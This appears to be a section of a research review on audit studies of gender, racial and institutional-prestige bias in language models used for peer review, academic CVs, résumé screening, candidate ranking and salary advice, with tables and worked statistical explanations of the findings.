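In list audits, the model has to recall people from its training data, so the effects of a scholar's fame and gender are hard to separate. Bias in peer review can be tested more cleanly with a paired audit, in which researchers keep the manuscript the same and change only the author line.

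In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 252 papers from 1 to 10. The papers had been submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The models rated each paper under the names of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. In a separate test, the researchers kept the university fixed and switched between four male and four female English names. The table gives the results for five of the models on accepted papers, as percentages of all comparisons. The remaining comparisons were ties.

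| Model | Higher-ranked university wins | Lower-ranked university wins | Man at MIT wins | Woman at MIT wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, for both accepted and rejected papers. Gender had a smaller effect with no consistent direction. QwQ 32B favoured women on accepted papers, whereas Gemini favoured men, most clearly on rejected papers from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. An author's status had larger effects. Most models rated a senior researcher's paper above an undergraduate's much more often than the reverse, and likewise rated papers by an author with 100 publications at top venues above papers by an author with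 none.

These preferences could change which papers are accepted. QwQ 32B would have accepted 21.4% of the rejected papers when they listed a higher-ranked university and 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% of the accepted papers with the higher-ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also argue that models are much more biased than their final ratings show. A model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one. If it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, it outputs 6, but the weighted average is 6.4. The researchers call this average a soft rating. With Ministral 8B, higher-ranked universities won 4.3% of comparisons on ordinary ratings and 68.6% on soft ones. The researchers suggest that post-training has masked the preference without removing it.

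The jump occurs mainly because soft ratings break most of the ties, since a difference of only 0.01 points counts as a win. The lower-ranked universities therefore win more often too, up from 1.5% to 26.6%. When ties are left out, the higher-ranked universities won 74% of the ordinary comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. For this model, the soft ratings show many tiny differences in the same direction, but not a stronger preference.

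### Prestige, nationality and race

The gap between universities in this experiment may reflect authors' apparent nationality and ethnicity as well as the universities' prestige. The researchers matched authors' names to each university's country, and the lower-ranked group included universities in Africa, so moving a paper from one group to the other could change all three. In one review, Gemini treated an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources, which could be a response to the university or to Nigeria. The gender test used only English names, so it gives no separate estimate for race.

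In an experiment described in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), a model rated 330 economics papers under 20 different author names and six universities, and once with no author shown. The prominent universities were in the United States and Britain, and the less prominent ones were in South Africa, Singapore and Thailand. According to a summary in *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model gave papers higher ratings under the names of top male economists or elite institutions than it gave the same papers without names. The effect of gender is hard to separate from the effect of reputation in that result, because a famous name conveys both.

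Howell and colleagues designed their own audit to separate these factors. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that both universities in each pair were in the same state. They combined each university with 40 names that signalled gender and race, and attached every combination to each of ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assessed each version 50 times on each of five prompts, first as an editor and then as a specialist reviewer. The audit produced 402,500 responses, including a small number for anonymous versions of the papers.

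GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Removing the author line from a paper may therefore not be enough to hide who wrote it.

University prestige had the clearest effect. Papers from the two less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer, and the reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. Because the scale ends at 100, a 1% drop is at most one point. Gender and race had even smaller effects. The editor's scores were 0.2% lower for women and 0.2% lower for Black authors, and the reviewer's were 0.3% lower for Black authors. Neither gender nor race had a significant overall effect on rejections.

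Women tended to be rejected more often than men at the less prestigious universities and less often at Harvard and Stanford, so the two tendencies largely cancelled out in the average. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates differed by 1.6 percentage points between the two groups of universities. This difference remained significant after correction for the large number of comparisons, although neither tendency was significant on its own. A similar pattern for Black authors, with more rejections at the prestigious universities, was not significant after the correction.

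Both of the larger review experiments included GPT-4o-mini. It slightly favoured women's papers in one and slightly penalised them in the other, but favoured prestigious institutions in both. The gender effects are so small that a different choice of papers or prompt wording could easily reverse them. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid demographic bias but have not made a comparable effort with institutional status. This explanation fits the results, but neither experiment compared a model before and after such training.

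A preference for prestige is not in itself unequal treatment by gender or race, even if it disadvantages groups that are less likely to work at famous universities. Human reviewers show the same preference. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for people at top institutions. They also cite an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. Because no human reviewers assessed the ten papers under the same conditions, the audit cannot show whether GPT-4o-mini is more sensitive to status than people are.

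### Assessing academic candidates

Evidence about scientists is much more limited than evidence about job applicants. The estimates for race in peer review come from one small model and ten papers, a far narrower base than in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. Those papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few of the decisions were close, and Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for borderline submissions. Peer review also grades a finished piece of work, and none of these experiments asked a model to choose between two equally qualified candidates for a research post.

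The nearest substitute is a test in which Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano the names, universities and fields from their audit and had it write 8,000 academic CVs. The model gave tenure, a permanent academic post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Among full-time teaching staff at American institutions in 2022–23, 53.7% of men and 40.8% of women had tenure. The model's rate was close to the real one for men but almost ten points too low for women, which nearly doubled the gap between them. The model also gave women and members of racial minorities weaker records on nearly all measures of productivity and impact.

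The model linked tenure to prestige. It gave tenure far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is actually more common at institutions that do less research.

The gender gap in these invented careers is far larger than any gender effect in the reviews. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose, but a likely reason is that the reviewing model was given a whole paper to assess, while the model writing CVs was given only a name, a field and a university. Piantadosi's prompt gave even less information. A user who asks for a draft speaker biography and supplies only a name and an affiliation gives the model about as little information as the CV test did, so the draft may credit a woman with fewer achievements than she has.

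## Matched résumés: which candidates models prefer overall

Experiments on job applicants are far larger than those on scientists, and most that tested chat models found a small preference for women. The results for race are inconsistent. In some experiments the models scored Black men below White men, while in others they scored Black candidates above White ones. In a 2024 experiment on models that rank résumés by similarity to a job description, White and male names did much better. The inconsistency is partly due to researchers giving the models different tasks.

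### Scoring candidates one at a time

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs in five states. The researchers assembled each one at random from real work histories, degrees and skills, then added a name that signalled both race and gender. With so many résumés, random assignment gives every group practically the same average qualifications, so a difference in average scores measures the effect of the name even without matched pairs.

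GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men, and Black men 0.30 points lower than White men. Both results held when An and colleagues added a real job posting to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. The preference for women was stronger, and the penalty for Black men weaker, on résumés from California and New York than on those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers treat this political pattern as only suggestive, because they compared just five states and the prompt didn't mention politics.

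For the 2025 version in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. All five models scored women higher, according to the researchers' summary for general readers, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The researchers write in one place that most of the models penalised Black men and in another that all five did. "Most" is the safer reading, since they write "many models" in the journal abstract.

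Invented résumés are usually tidier and more alike than real ones. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, therefore started from real applications for teaching jobs. They obtained these from a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 applicants who had sent a résumé and recorded a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, picked at random, so that the college no longer hinted at race.

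Each model read the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, wrote a short summary of the candidate, and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. In the published version, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) report that the models slightly favoured women over men and non-White candidates over White ones. In the supplement, which covers 11 models, the researchers convert the ratings into hiring rates at different cut-offs. The gaps were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cut-offs.

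The researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 favoured minority teachers as a better match for pupils in the racially diverse Texas district. The pattern persisted when they moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. It also persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance.

The teaching data also show why pass rates alone can mislead. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications, White applicants were more likely than Black and Hispanic applicants to get at least a 4 but less likely to get a 5, although the estimates were imprecise. Almost all 11 models would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. Those gaps combine any reaction to the name with real differences between applicants. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the ratios for GPT-3.5, so the gaps probably arose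 mostly from the rest of the application, which can still contain clues to race and gender, such as a previous job or a way of speaking.

*Minimal But Conditional*, the July 2026 audit designed to provoke bias, found very small race and gender effects in three newer models. A positive control showed that these models distinguished stronger candidates from weaker ones, so the small gaps didn't arise because the models treated all résumés alike. The one open-weight model in the audit did react to a few explicit signals of minority status. The audit tested only three models, so the result may not hold for others of the same generation.

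### Choosing between two candidates

Gaps look much larger when models must choose between two candidates. Rozado gave 22 models 700 job descriptions, ten for each of 70 professions. Each description came with two CVs from the right profession, one for a man and one for a woman. Language models had written all the CVs and job descriptions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Models also chose women more often than men in every profession, although the margin for carpenters was not significant.

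Because Rozado showed each pair again with the names exchanged, a model that always preferred the same CV, or always the first candidate listed, would choose the woman once and the man once. Let *w* be the share of CV pairs in which the model chose the woman both times, and *m* the share in which it chose the man both times. Then:

share of choices that went to women = ½ + (*w* − *m*)/2

The left side is 56.9%, so *w* − *m* is 13.8%. This means that out of every 100 pairs of CVs, the woman won both times in about 14 more pairs than the man did. The order of the candidates had about twice as large an effect, since the models chose the first candidate 27 percentage points more often than the second.

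Rozado also varied the strength of the gender cue. When each CV had an extra line stating the candidate's gender, the share of choices that went to women rose to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, balanced between men and women, the preference disappeared. The models were therefore very likely reacting to gender and not to some accidental difference between the CVs. Larger models and models that reason step by step were no less biased.

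The gender difference was negligible when models rated one CV at a time. Rozado reports average scores of 8.61 out of 10 for men and 8.65 for women in the 2025 preprint. If all the scores were whole numbers, that difference would amount to four CVs in every hundred gaining a point from having a woman's name. The forced choices used the same models and CVs, so the contrast between the two sets of results must come from the task.

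The direction of a racial preference may also depend on the task. *FAIRE* (2025) compared direct scoring with ranking in five models. When GPT-4o scored résumés, it gave those that signalled an Asian candidate 0.29 points more than the original version. When it ranked résumés, it placed Black candidates ahead of Native American candidates, at average positions of 2.6 and 3.8. Even two models from the same company can differ. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored résumés, the largest gap between groups was only 0.03 points.

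### Ranking by similarity

Some hiring software never asks a model for an opinion. It searches a pile of résumés much as a search engine looks for relevant pages. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated this with three embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and developers train it so that related texts get similar vectors. If *r* is the vector for a résumé and *d* the vector for a job description, both scaled to length 1, the similarity of the two texts is:

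similarity = *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*d*ₙ

A higher total means a closer match. Changing the name at the top of a résumé changes the résumé's vector slightly, which changes its place in the ranking.

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names on each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each job description, they took the 10% of résumés most similar to it and checked whether each group was equally represented among them. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

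White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names were ahead in 51.9% of the gender tests and female names in 11.1%. These percentages are shares of tests, not of candidates. White men were significantly ahead of Black men in all 27 tests that compared them. In a 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan describe this result as Black men's résumés being selected 0% of the time compared with White men's. The 0% does not mean that no Black man made a shortlist, and it does not show how large the margins were. In a test with 160 selected résumés, the minimum in this experiment, a split of 58% to 42% would be enough for a significant lead.

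The race result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When they repeated the race tests with White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

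So the models may have been favouring familiar names over rare ones, whatever race the names suggested. If Black applicants in a real pool have rarer names, they would lose places either way. The original set of names is therefore a better guide to what might happen in practice, while the frequency-matched set is more useful for working out why.

Names also had a larger effect when résumés were shorter. Cutting résumés down to a name and a job title raised the share of gender tests with a significant difference from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. The length of a résumé can therefore affect even which gender a model prefers.

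### Why the results differ

The table summarises the five main experiments. For An and colleagues, the results are those for GPT-3.5.

| Experiment | Models and task | Applications | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 5 models, score from 0 to 100 | About 361,000 fictitious résumés | Women 0.45 points higher | Black men 0.30 points below White men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 11 models, rating from 1 to 5 | 801 real applications, eight versions each | Women slightly higher | Non-White candidates slightly higher |
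| Rozado | 22 models, choice between two CVs | Model-written CVs for 70 professions | Women chosen 56.9% of the time | Not tested |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models, ranking by similarity | 554 publicly available résumés | Men ahead in 51.9% of tests | White names ahead in 85.1% of tests |
| *Minimal But Conditional* | 3 models, résumé evaluation | Résumés built for the audit | Very small effects | Very small effects |

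Training is one likely reason why the embedding models differ from chat models. All three derive from Mistral-7B, a base model, and developers fine-tuned them mainly to match related texts, whereas chat models go through post-training that discourages biased answers. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this post-training produced the slight preference they found for women and non-White candidates. If so, models without it would stay closer to the patterns in their pretraining text.

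GritLM, one of the three embedding models, only partly fits this hypothesis. Its developers trained it to generate text as well as to match it, and it was the only one of the three to favour female names in any of the main gender tests, which fits. But it also favoured White women over Black women in every occupation, which doesn't. Training also can't explain why the race result reversed when only the frequency of the names changed.

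Even experiments on GPT-3.5 gave conflicting results. An and colleagues found that it scored women higher than men, and Gaebler and colleagues found the same. But in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no audit, it put men forward 1.9 percentage points more often than women. The race results also conflict. GPT-3.5 rated Black teaching applicants above White ones, but in An and colleagues' experiment it scored Black candidates slightly lower overall.

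These contradictions could have several causes. Gaebler and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024, whereas Gao and colleagues give a release date of May 2023. The applications ranged from full interview transcripts to short standardised profiles, and the jobs also differed a great deal. Because the studies differed in so many ways, nobody can say which difference reversed the result. A claim that "GPT-3.5 favours women" therefore needs to specify the version and the task.

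The similarity of the candidates also matters. Rozado's CVs came from similar prompts and were about equally strong, so the models had little to choose by except the names and the order in which the CVs appeared. Gaebler and colleagues' applicants varied widely in experience and in how well they answered the interview questions. Rozado reasonably argues that closely matched candidates are typical of a final shortlist, but most applicants never reach one. The preference for women might shrink when one candidate is clearly better, but Rozado's experiment did not test this.

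Choice of names is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement among chat models. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 full names for each combination of race and gender, drawn from North Carolina voter records. Their estimates hardly changed when they allowed for the effects of individual names. Rozado used 110 male and 110 female first names from lists of popular names that ChatGPT supplied. Neither result is likely to depend on a few odd names, though the names could still differ between racial groups in other ways, such as the social class they suggest.

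### Black men and Black women

Race and gender have an intersectional effect when the effect of one depends on the other. GPT-3.5's scores in An and colleagues' study are a clear example. The table gives each group's average score relative to White men, adjusted for qualifications.

| | White | Black | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |
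| Women minus men | +0.223 | +0.682 | |

The overall gap between Black and White candidates is about −0.07, the average of −0.303 for Black men and +0.156 for Black women. This average is misleading for both groups, because the penalty for Black men was four times as large and Black women scored higher than anyone else. An auditor who compared only Black and White candidates would have found a gap too small to be significant at the usual 5% level and might have cleared the model.

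The overall figure for women is also misleading, because it averages a gap of 0.22 points among White candidates with one of 0.68 among Black candidates. In one analysis, An and colleagues pooled everyone who was female or Black, and this combined "minority" group scored 0.10 points above White men. That result makes the model appear to favour minorities, although the model penalises one of the three groups pooled.

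Adding separate effects of race and gender would also give the wrong prediction for Black women. Being a woman adds 0.223 points among White candidates, and being Black subtracts 0.303 points among men. Together, these effects predict that a Black woman will score 0.080 points below a White man, but she scores 0.379 above him. The 0.459-point difference comes from the combination of race and gender, and no test that examines them separately can detect it.

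Wilson and Caliskan also found that Black men fared worst. They lost to White men in every test, and they lost to Black women in 66.7% of tests and beat them in only 14.8%. The comparison with Black women is better evidence of an intersectional effect, because the Black male and Black female names were about equally frequent, so rarity cannot explain the gap. White men and White women differed significantly in only 44.4% of tests, and White women won slightly more of those. The models therefore showed no general preference for men among either White or Black candidates.

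The two experiments gave different results for Black women, though. GPT-3.5 scored them above White women, but the embedding models ranked them below White women in 48.1% of tests and above in 25.9%. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, for instance during negotiations over a car. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with Black women received the least favourable outcomes. So the penalty for Black men in résumé scoring can't be assumed to hold in other tasks.

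Gaebler and colleagues' result for Black candidates does not settle this question, because their main estimates include one effect for race and one for gender, but none for the combination. Black teaching applicants scored higher on average, but Black men could have had a much smaller advantage than Black women, or none.

### How much a small gap matters

A difference of 0.3 points out of 100 is trivial for most applicants, but it matters for those close to a cut-off. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so the lower average for Black men could come from six in every hundred losing five points, rather than from each of them losing 0.3. If an employer requires a score of 80 for an interview, an applicant who drops from 80 to 75 misses out, while one who drops from 95 to 90 is unaffected.

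About 35% of applicants reached that cut-off. An and colleagues calculated that, compared with otherwise similar White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Across the five models in the published version, these gaps ranged from about one to three points.

For an employer with 10,000 equally qualified Black male applicants, a gap of 1.4 points means 140 fewer interviews, and a gap of three points means 300. Each applicant faces a small extra risk, but the employer still treats many people unequally. The four-fifths rule would not flag this, because about 33% of Black men and 36% of Black women would pass, and 33 is more than 90% of 36, well above the rule's 80% threshold.

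Some estimates of the total harm are too high. In VoxDev, An and colleagues write that the gaps could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States, even if employers used the models only for entry-level jobs. But 820,000 is 1.4% of about 59 million, which is roughly the number of White women in the entire US labour force, not just in entry-level jobs. The estimate also assumes that every employer uses the same cut-off. And scoring women higher doesn't create more vacancies, so part of the effect would be a change in who gets the existing jobs.

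Statistical significance shows only that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If An and colleagues' four groups were equal in size, each had about 90,000 résumés, and the margin of error on a difference in pass rates was about 0.4 points. A gap of 1.4 points is well outside that margin. With 1,000 résumés per group, the margin would be about 4 points, and the same gap would not be statistically significant, even though the bias would be just as large.

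In Rozado's single-CV ratings, men's and women's scores differed by 0.04 points. A difference this small would rarely change a decision, although it would arise by chance less than once in 10⁵⁶ experiments. Rozado found no significant difference for any single model, which is hard to reconcile with such a strong pooled result unless the separate tests used less of the data.

Random variation in a model's answers can matter more to an individual applicant than the gap between groups. In preliminary tests, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same teaching application varied by around half a point on the five-point scale. They designed their experiment to detect group differences of 0.1 points. The result for an applicant near the cut-off may therefore depend more on chance than on the applicant's name. Random variation evens out over many applications, but a penalty attached to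 a name recurs each time an employer uses the same model in the same way.

The effect of a gap also depends on how many people the employer selects. If 35% of one group and 34% of another pass, their chances are nearly equal. But if the employer interviews only the top few, the same one-point gap could mean 3% against 2%. One group would then be 50% more likely to get an interview, and the four-fifths rule would flag the result. Gaebler and colleagues found their largest gaps at the highest cut-offs, so the gap may well be larger when fewer candidates get interviews. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of 10 to 11 points using prompts with more realistic hiring details, which is another reason not to treat one to three points as an upper limit.

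Using a model to choose between two finalists is closer to Rozado's forced-choice test. If a man and a woman have about equally good CVs and their names are the only cue to gender, the model would choose the woman about 57% of the time. If the employer always lists the man first, the models' preference for the first candidate would probably outweigh their preference for women.

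## Whether bias follows the gender balance of the occupation

A model can favour women on average and still penalise them in particular jobs. One hypothesis is that the bias depends on the gender balance of the occupation, with models marking people down in jobs done mostly by the other gender. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among human employers, who tended to favour women for customer-facing work and men for manual work. If models behave the same way, two studies could reach opposite overall results because they tested different jobs.

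### Separating the writer from the scorer

The most direct test is *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. The researchers had models write résumés for applicants and then score them for employers. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the six models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, which works out at 60 per model for each occupation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompt.

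If a woman's résumé ends up with a lower score than a man's, the cause could be the text or the scorer's reaction to the applicant's gender. The researchers separated the two by having models score the same document with the stated gender swapped. Call the text that a model wrote for a woman *A* and the text it wrote for a man *B*, and let *s* be the score. The total gap then has two parts:

*s*(*A*, woman) − *s*(*B*, man) = [*s*(*A*, woman) − *s*(*A*, man)] + [*s*(*A*, man) − *s*(*B*, man)]

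Only the label changes in the first bracket, so any difference there is bias in evaluation, while only the text changes in the second, so any difference there comes from the writing. With made-up scores of 76 for *A* labelled as a woman's, 77 for *A* labelled as a man's and 78 for *B* labelled as a man's, the total gap is −2, and each bracket contributes −1. An analyst could instead swap the label on *B*, which would give a different split if models reacted more strongly to the label on one text than on the other.

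Both stages contributed. When models wrote for women, they more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess from the remaining words whether each résumé was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing if the two groups were equal in size. Deleting the name from a model-written résumé may therefore not hide the applicant's gender, although a program trained for this task is probably better at guessing it than a recruiter would be.

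*Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (2024) reports an earlier test in which models wrote applicants' answers to interview questions for 60 jobs, half of them male-dominated and half female-dominated. The answers followed gender stereotypes, most strongly in the male-dominated jobs. The Bocconi study also links the wording to the score. When its researchers gave the models detailed information about the applicant's education and experience, the differences in wording shrank, but the bias in evaluation remained.

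### Small gaps in opposite directions

Averaged over all 98 occupations, women's and men's scores were nearly equal. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. A paired audit that reports only an average can miss these gaps because they offset each other.

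A gap of 2.7% is small, but larger than most of the overall gaps in earlier experiments. On a score of 80 out of 100, it is about 2.2 points, nearly five times the advantage GPT-3.5 gave women in An and colleagues' experiment. The scales may not be comparable, so this ratio is rough.

The researchers also simulated a first round of screening. In the occupations with under 10% women, a woman's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. This gap can be larger than the 2.7% difference in scores because the pass rate depends on how large that difference is compared with the spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve and half the applicants pass, a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation would produce a 4.8-point gap.

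The four-fifths rule would flag a 4.8-point gap only if fewer than 24% of men passed.

The near-zero average is also a poor guide to who would be affected. It comes from an experiment that tested both genders in every occupation, whereas real applicants mostly belong to the gender that already dominates the field. Suppose 50 women and 950 men apply for a job, and half of each group would pass without bias. A 4.8-point penalty against women would reduce the expected number of women who pass from 25 to 22.6, and their share of everyone who passes from 5% to about 4.5%. Few people would lose out, but they would be women trying to enter a field with few women. The same would happen to men who apply for female-dominated jobs. This pattern of bias would therefore increase gender segregation between occupations even though neither gender lost on average.

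Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, warns in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any specific occupation. His claim goes slightly beyond the figures, which cover only the two extremes, so occupations in between may be treated fairly. His advice to audit each occupation separately is sound either way. He also calls AI a mirror of the labour market. If it is, it reflects the gender imbalance only faintly, since the penalty is under 3% in these occupations, which are more than 90% male.

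### Pay and instructions

In pay recommendations, unlike scores, women's disadvantage in some jobs was not cancelled out by an advantage in others. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women than for comparable men, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. The gap reached about $186 in occupations where women actually earn much less than men. An applicant who asks a model what salary to request could take its answer as a valuation of her work and ask for less than a man would, even if the model is only predicting what employers pay. SMC España's expert notes that the gap in the models' recommendations was far smaller than the real pay gap.

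The result also depended on how the researchers indicated the applicant's gender. When they used male and female names instead of an explicit statement, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency.

The researchers then tried to correct the scores with instructions. Asking for gender neutrality changed very little. Telling the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% in every occupation. That is over seven times men's lead in the most male-dominated jobs, and women were already ahead in the most female-dominated ones. An instruction that shifts scores the same way in every job can't correct a bias that favours men in some jobs and women in others. Carrasco Farré says that, in his experience, many companies rely on this sort of instruction.

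### Six models and the same Indian job postings

The Bocconi models were all given a résumé, but in *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave models almost no information about the candidates. They showed six open models, each with roughly 8 billion parameters, 332,044 English-language postings from India's National Career Services, a government job portal. For each posting, the model read the job title and description and had to say whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get the interview, given that both were equally qualified. Because the candidates were distinguished only by "Mr." or "Ms.", no name could hint at social class.

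The female callback rate is the share of choices that went to the female candidate, Ms. X, excluding cases where the model declined to choose. It ranged from 1.4% for Mistral's Ministral to 87.3% for Google's Gemma 2. The most balanced model, Llama 3.1, chose the woman 41.0% of the time. It also declined to choose in 6% of cases, more often than any other model.

All six models saw the same postings, so the gender balance of the jobs cannot explain an 86-point difference between them. These figures also come from forced choices, which give little indication of how strong each preference is. To remove the effect of the overall preference, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi took the probability each model assigned to choosing the woman and adjusted the cut-off for each model until exactly half its choices went to women. They then checked which jobs those were.

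Their measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ Σ |*f*ⱼ/*F* − *m*ⱼ/*M*|

Here *f*ⱼ and *m*ⱼ are the numbers of postings in occupation *j* for which the model chose the woman and the man, and *F* and *M* are the totals over all occupations. *D* would be zero if a model chose the woman for the same share of postings in every occupation. If there were two occupations with equal numbers of postings, and a model chose the woman for 60% of postings in one and 40% in the other, *D* would be 20%.

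After the adjustment, *D* ranged from 21% for Qwen 2.5 and IBM's Granite 3.1 to 38% for Gemma. In the two-occupation example, 38% would mean choosing the woman for 69% of postings in one occupation and 31% in the other. The models chose women more often in occupations such as personal care and less often in construction and extraction. Gemma chose women far more often than any other model, yet it also separated men and women by occupation the most.

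Most of the models also steered women towards worse-paid jobs. For Llama 3.1, advertised wages were about 9% lower in the jobs that went to women than in those that went to men, and for Ministral they were about 57% lower. But for the older Llama 3, they were about 16% higher. These comparisons cover only the 36% of postings that stated a salary.

When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to be highly open to experience, it chose the woman more than 95% of the time, and gender segregation between occupations rose. With a disagreeable personality, it chose the woman only 11% of the time, segregation fell, and the model more often refused to choose, citing discrimination. An instruction can evidently make the model favour women more while also making it stereotype jobs more, or reduce both.

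### Truck drivers, nurses and finance chiefs

The models in the Indian experiment had no evidence of ability. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested whether the same pattern appears when a model can read a full CV. They built fictitious Mexican CVs for six occupations, using common Mexican names and employers from the country's 500 largest companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2,350 CVs per occupation (14,100 in all) on a scale from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed. It then scored each CV again with only the first name and stated gender changed.

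GPT-4o received the CVs in groups of ten. Before the second round, the researchers reshuffled the CVs into new groups and gave each a new ID number so that the model could not compare the two versions of a candidate. A CV's score may depend on the other nine in its group, but the reshuffling makes that a source of random variation rather than bias.

Candidates for truck driving and software development scored lower when presented as women, while candidates for nursing and primary teaching scored lower when presented as men. So four of the occupations fit the hypothesis, in a country whose names, universities and employers differ from those in the US experiments.

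The clear exception is chief financial officer, a male-dominated job for which GPT-4o scored women higher. Human judges in Mexico seem to favor men for finance jobs. Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates ranked men above women for financial manager and accountant positions, and women above men for cleaning jobs. So the model did not simply copy a local stereotype for senior finance posts.

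*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) provides much looser evidence of a similar exception. It describes a test in which four models wrote stories about people in various occupations, and compares the characters with official US employment figures. Nurses and receptionists were almost always women, and butchers and firefighters almost always men. But only 6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's chief executives were men, compared with 69% in the official figures, and only 1% of its lawyers were men, compared with 61%. Writing a story doesn't involve judging a candidate, but both results suggest that developers' efforts against stereotypes may have concentrated on prestigious professions and left manual trades alone.

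Software work makes this explanation less convincing. Women made up 99% of the software engineers in Gemini's stories, although men hold about 80% of such jobs in the US. But GPT-4o gave women lower ratings as software developers in the Mexican CVs. The difference could come from the model or the task, and there are too few occupations to tell whether prestige is what the exceptions have in common.

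There is more evidence of bias against men in female-dominated fields, at least among older models. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was strongest in healthcare.

The October 2026 audit *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* had three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score a male and a female nurse and choose one of them for a task. The two nurses' scores never differed for technical procedures, and they differed by an average of 0.06 points for patient education and other relational work. Men scored noticeably lower only for intimate care, by 3.6 points on average.

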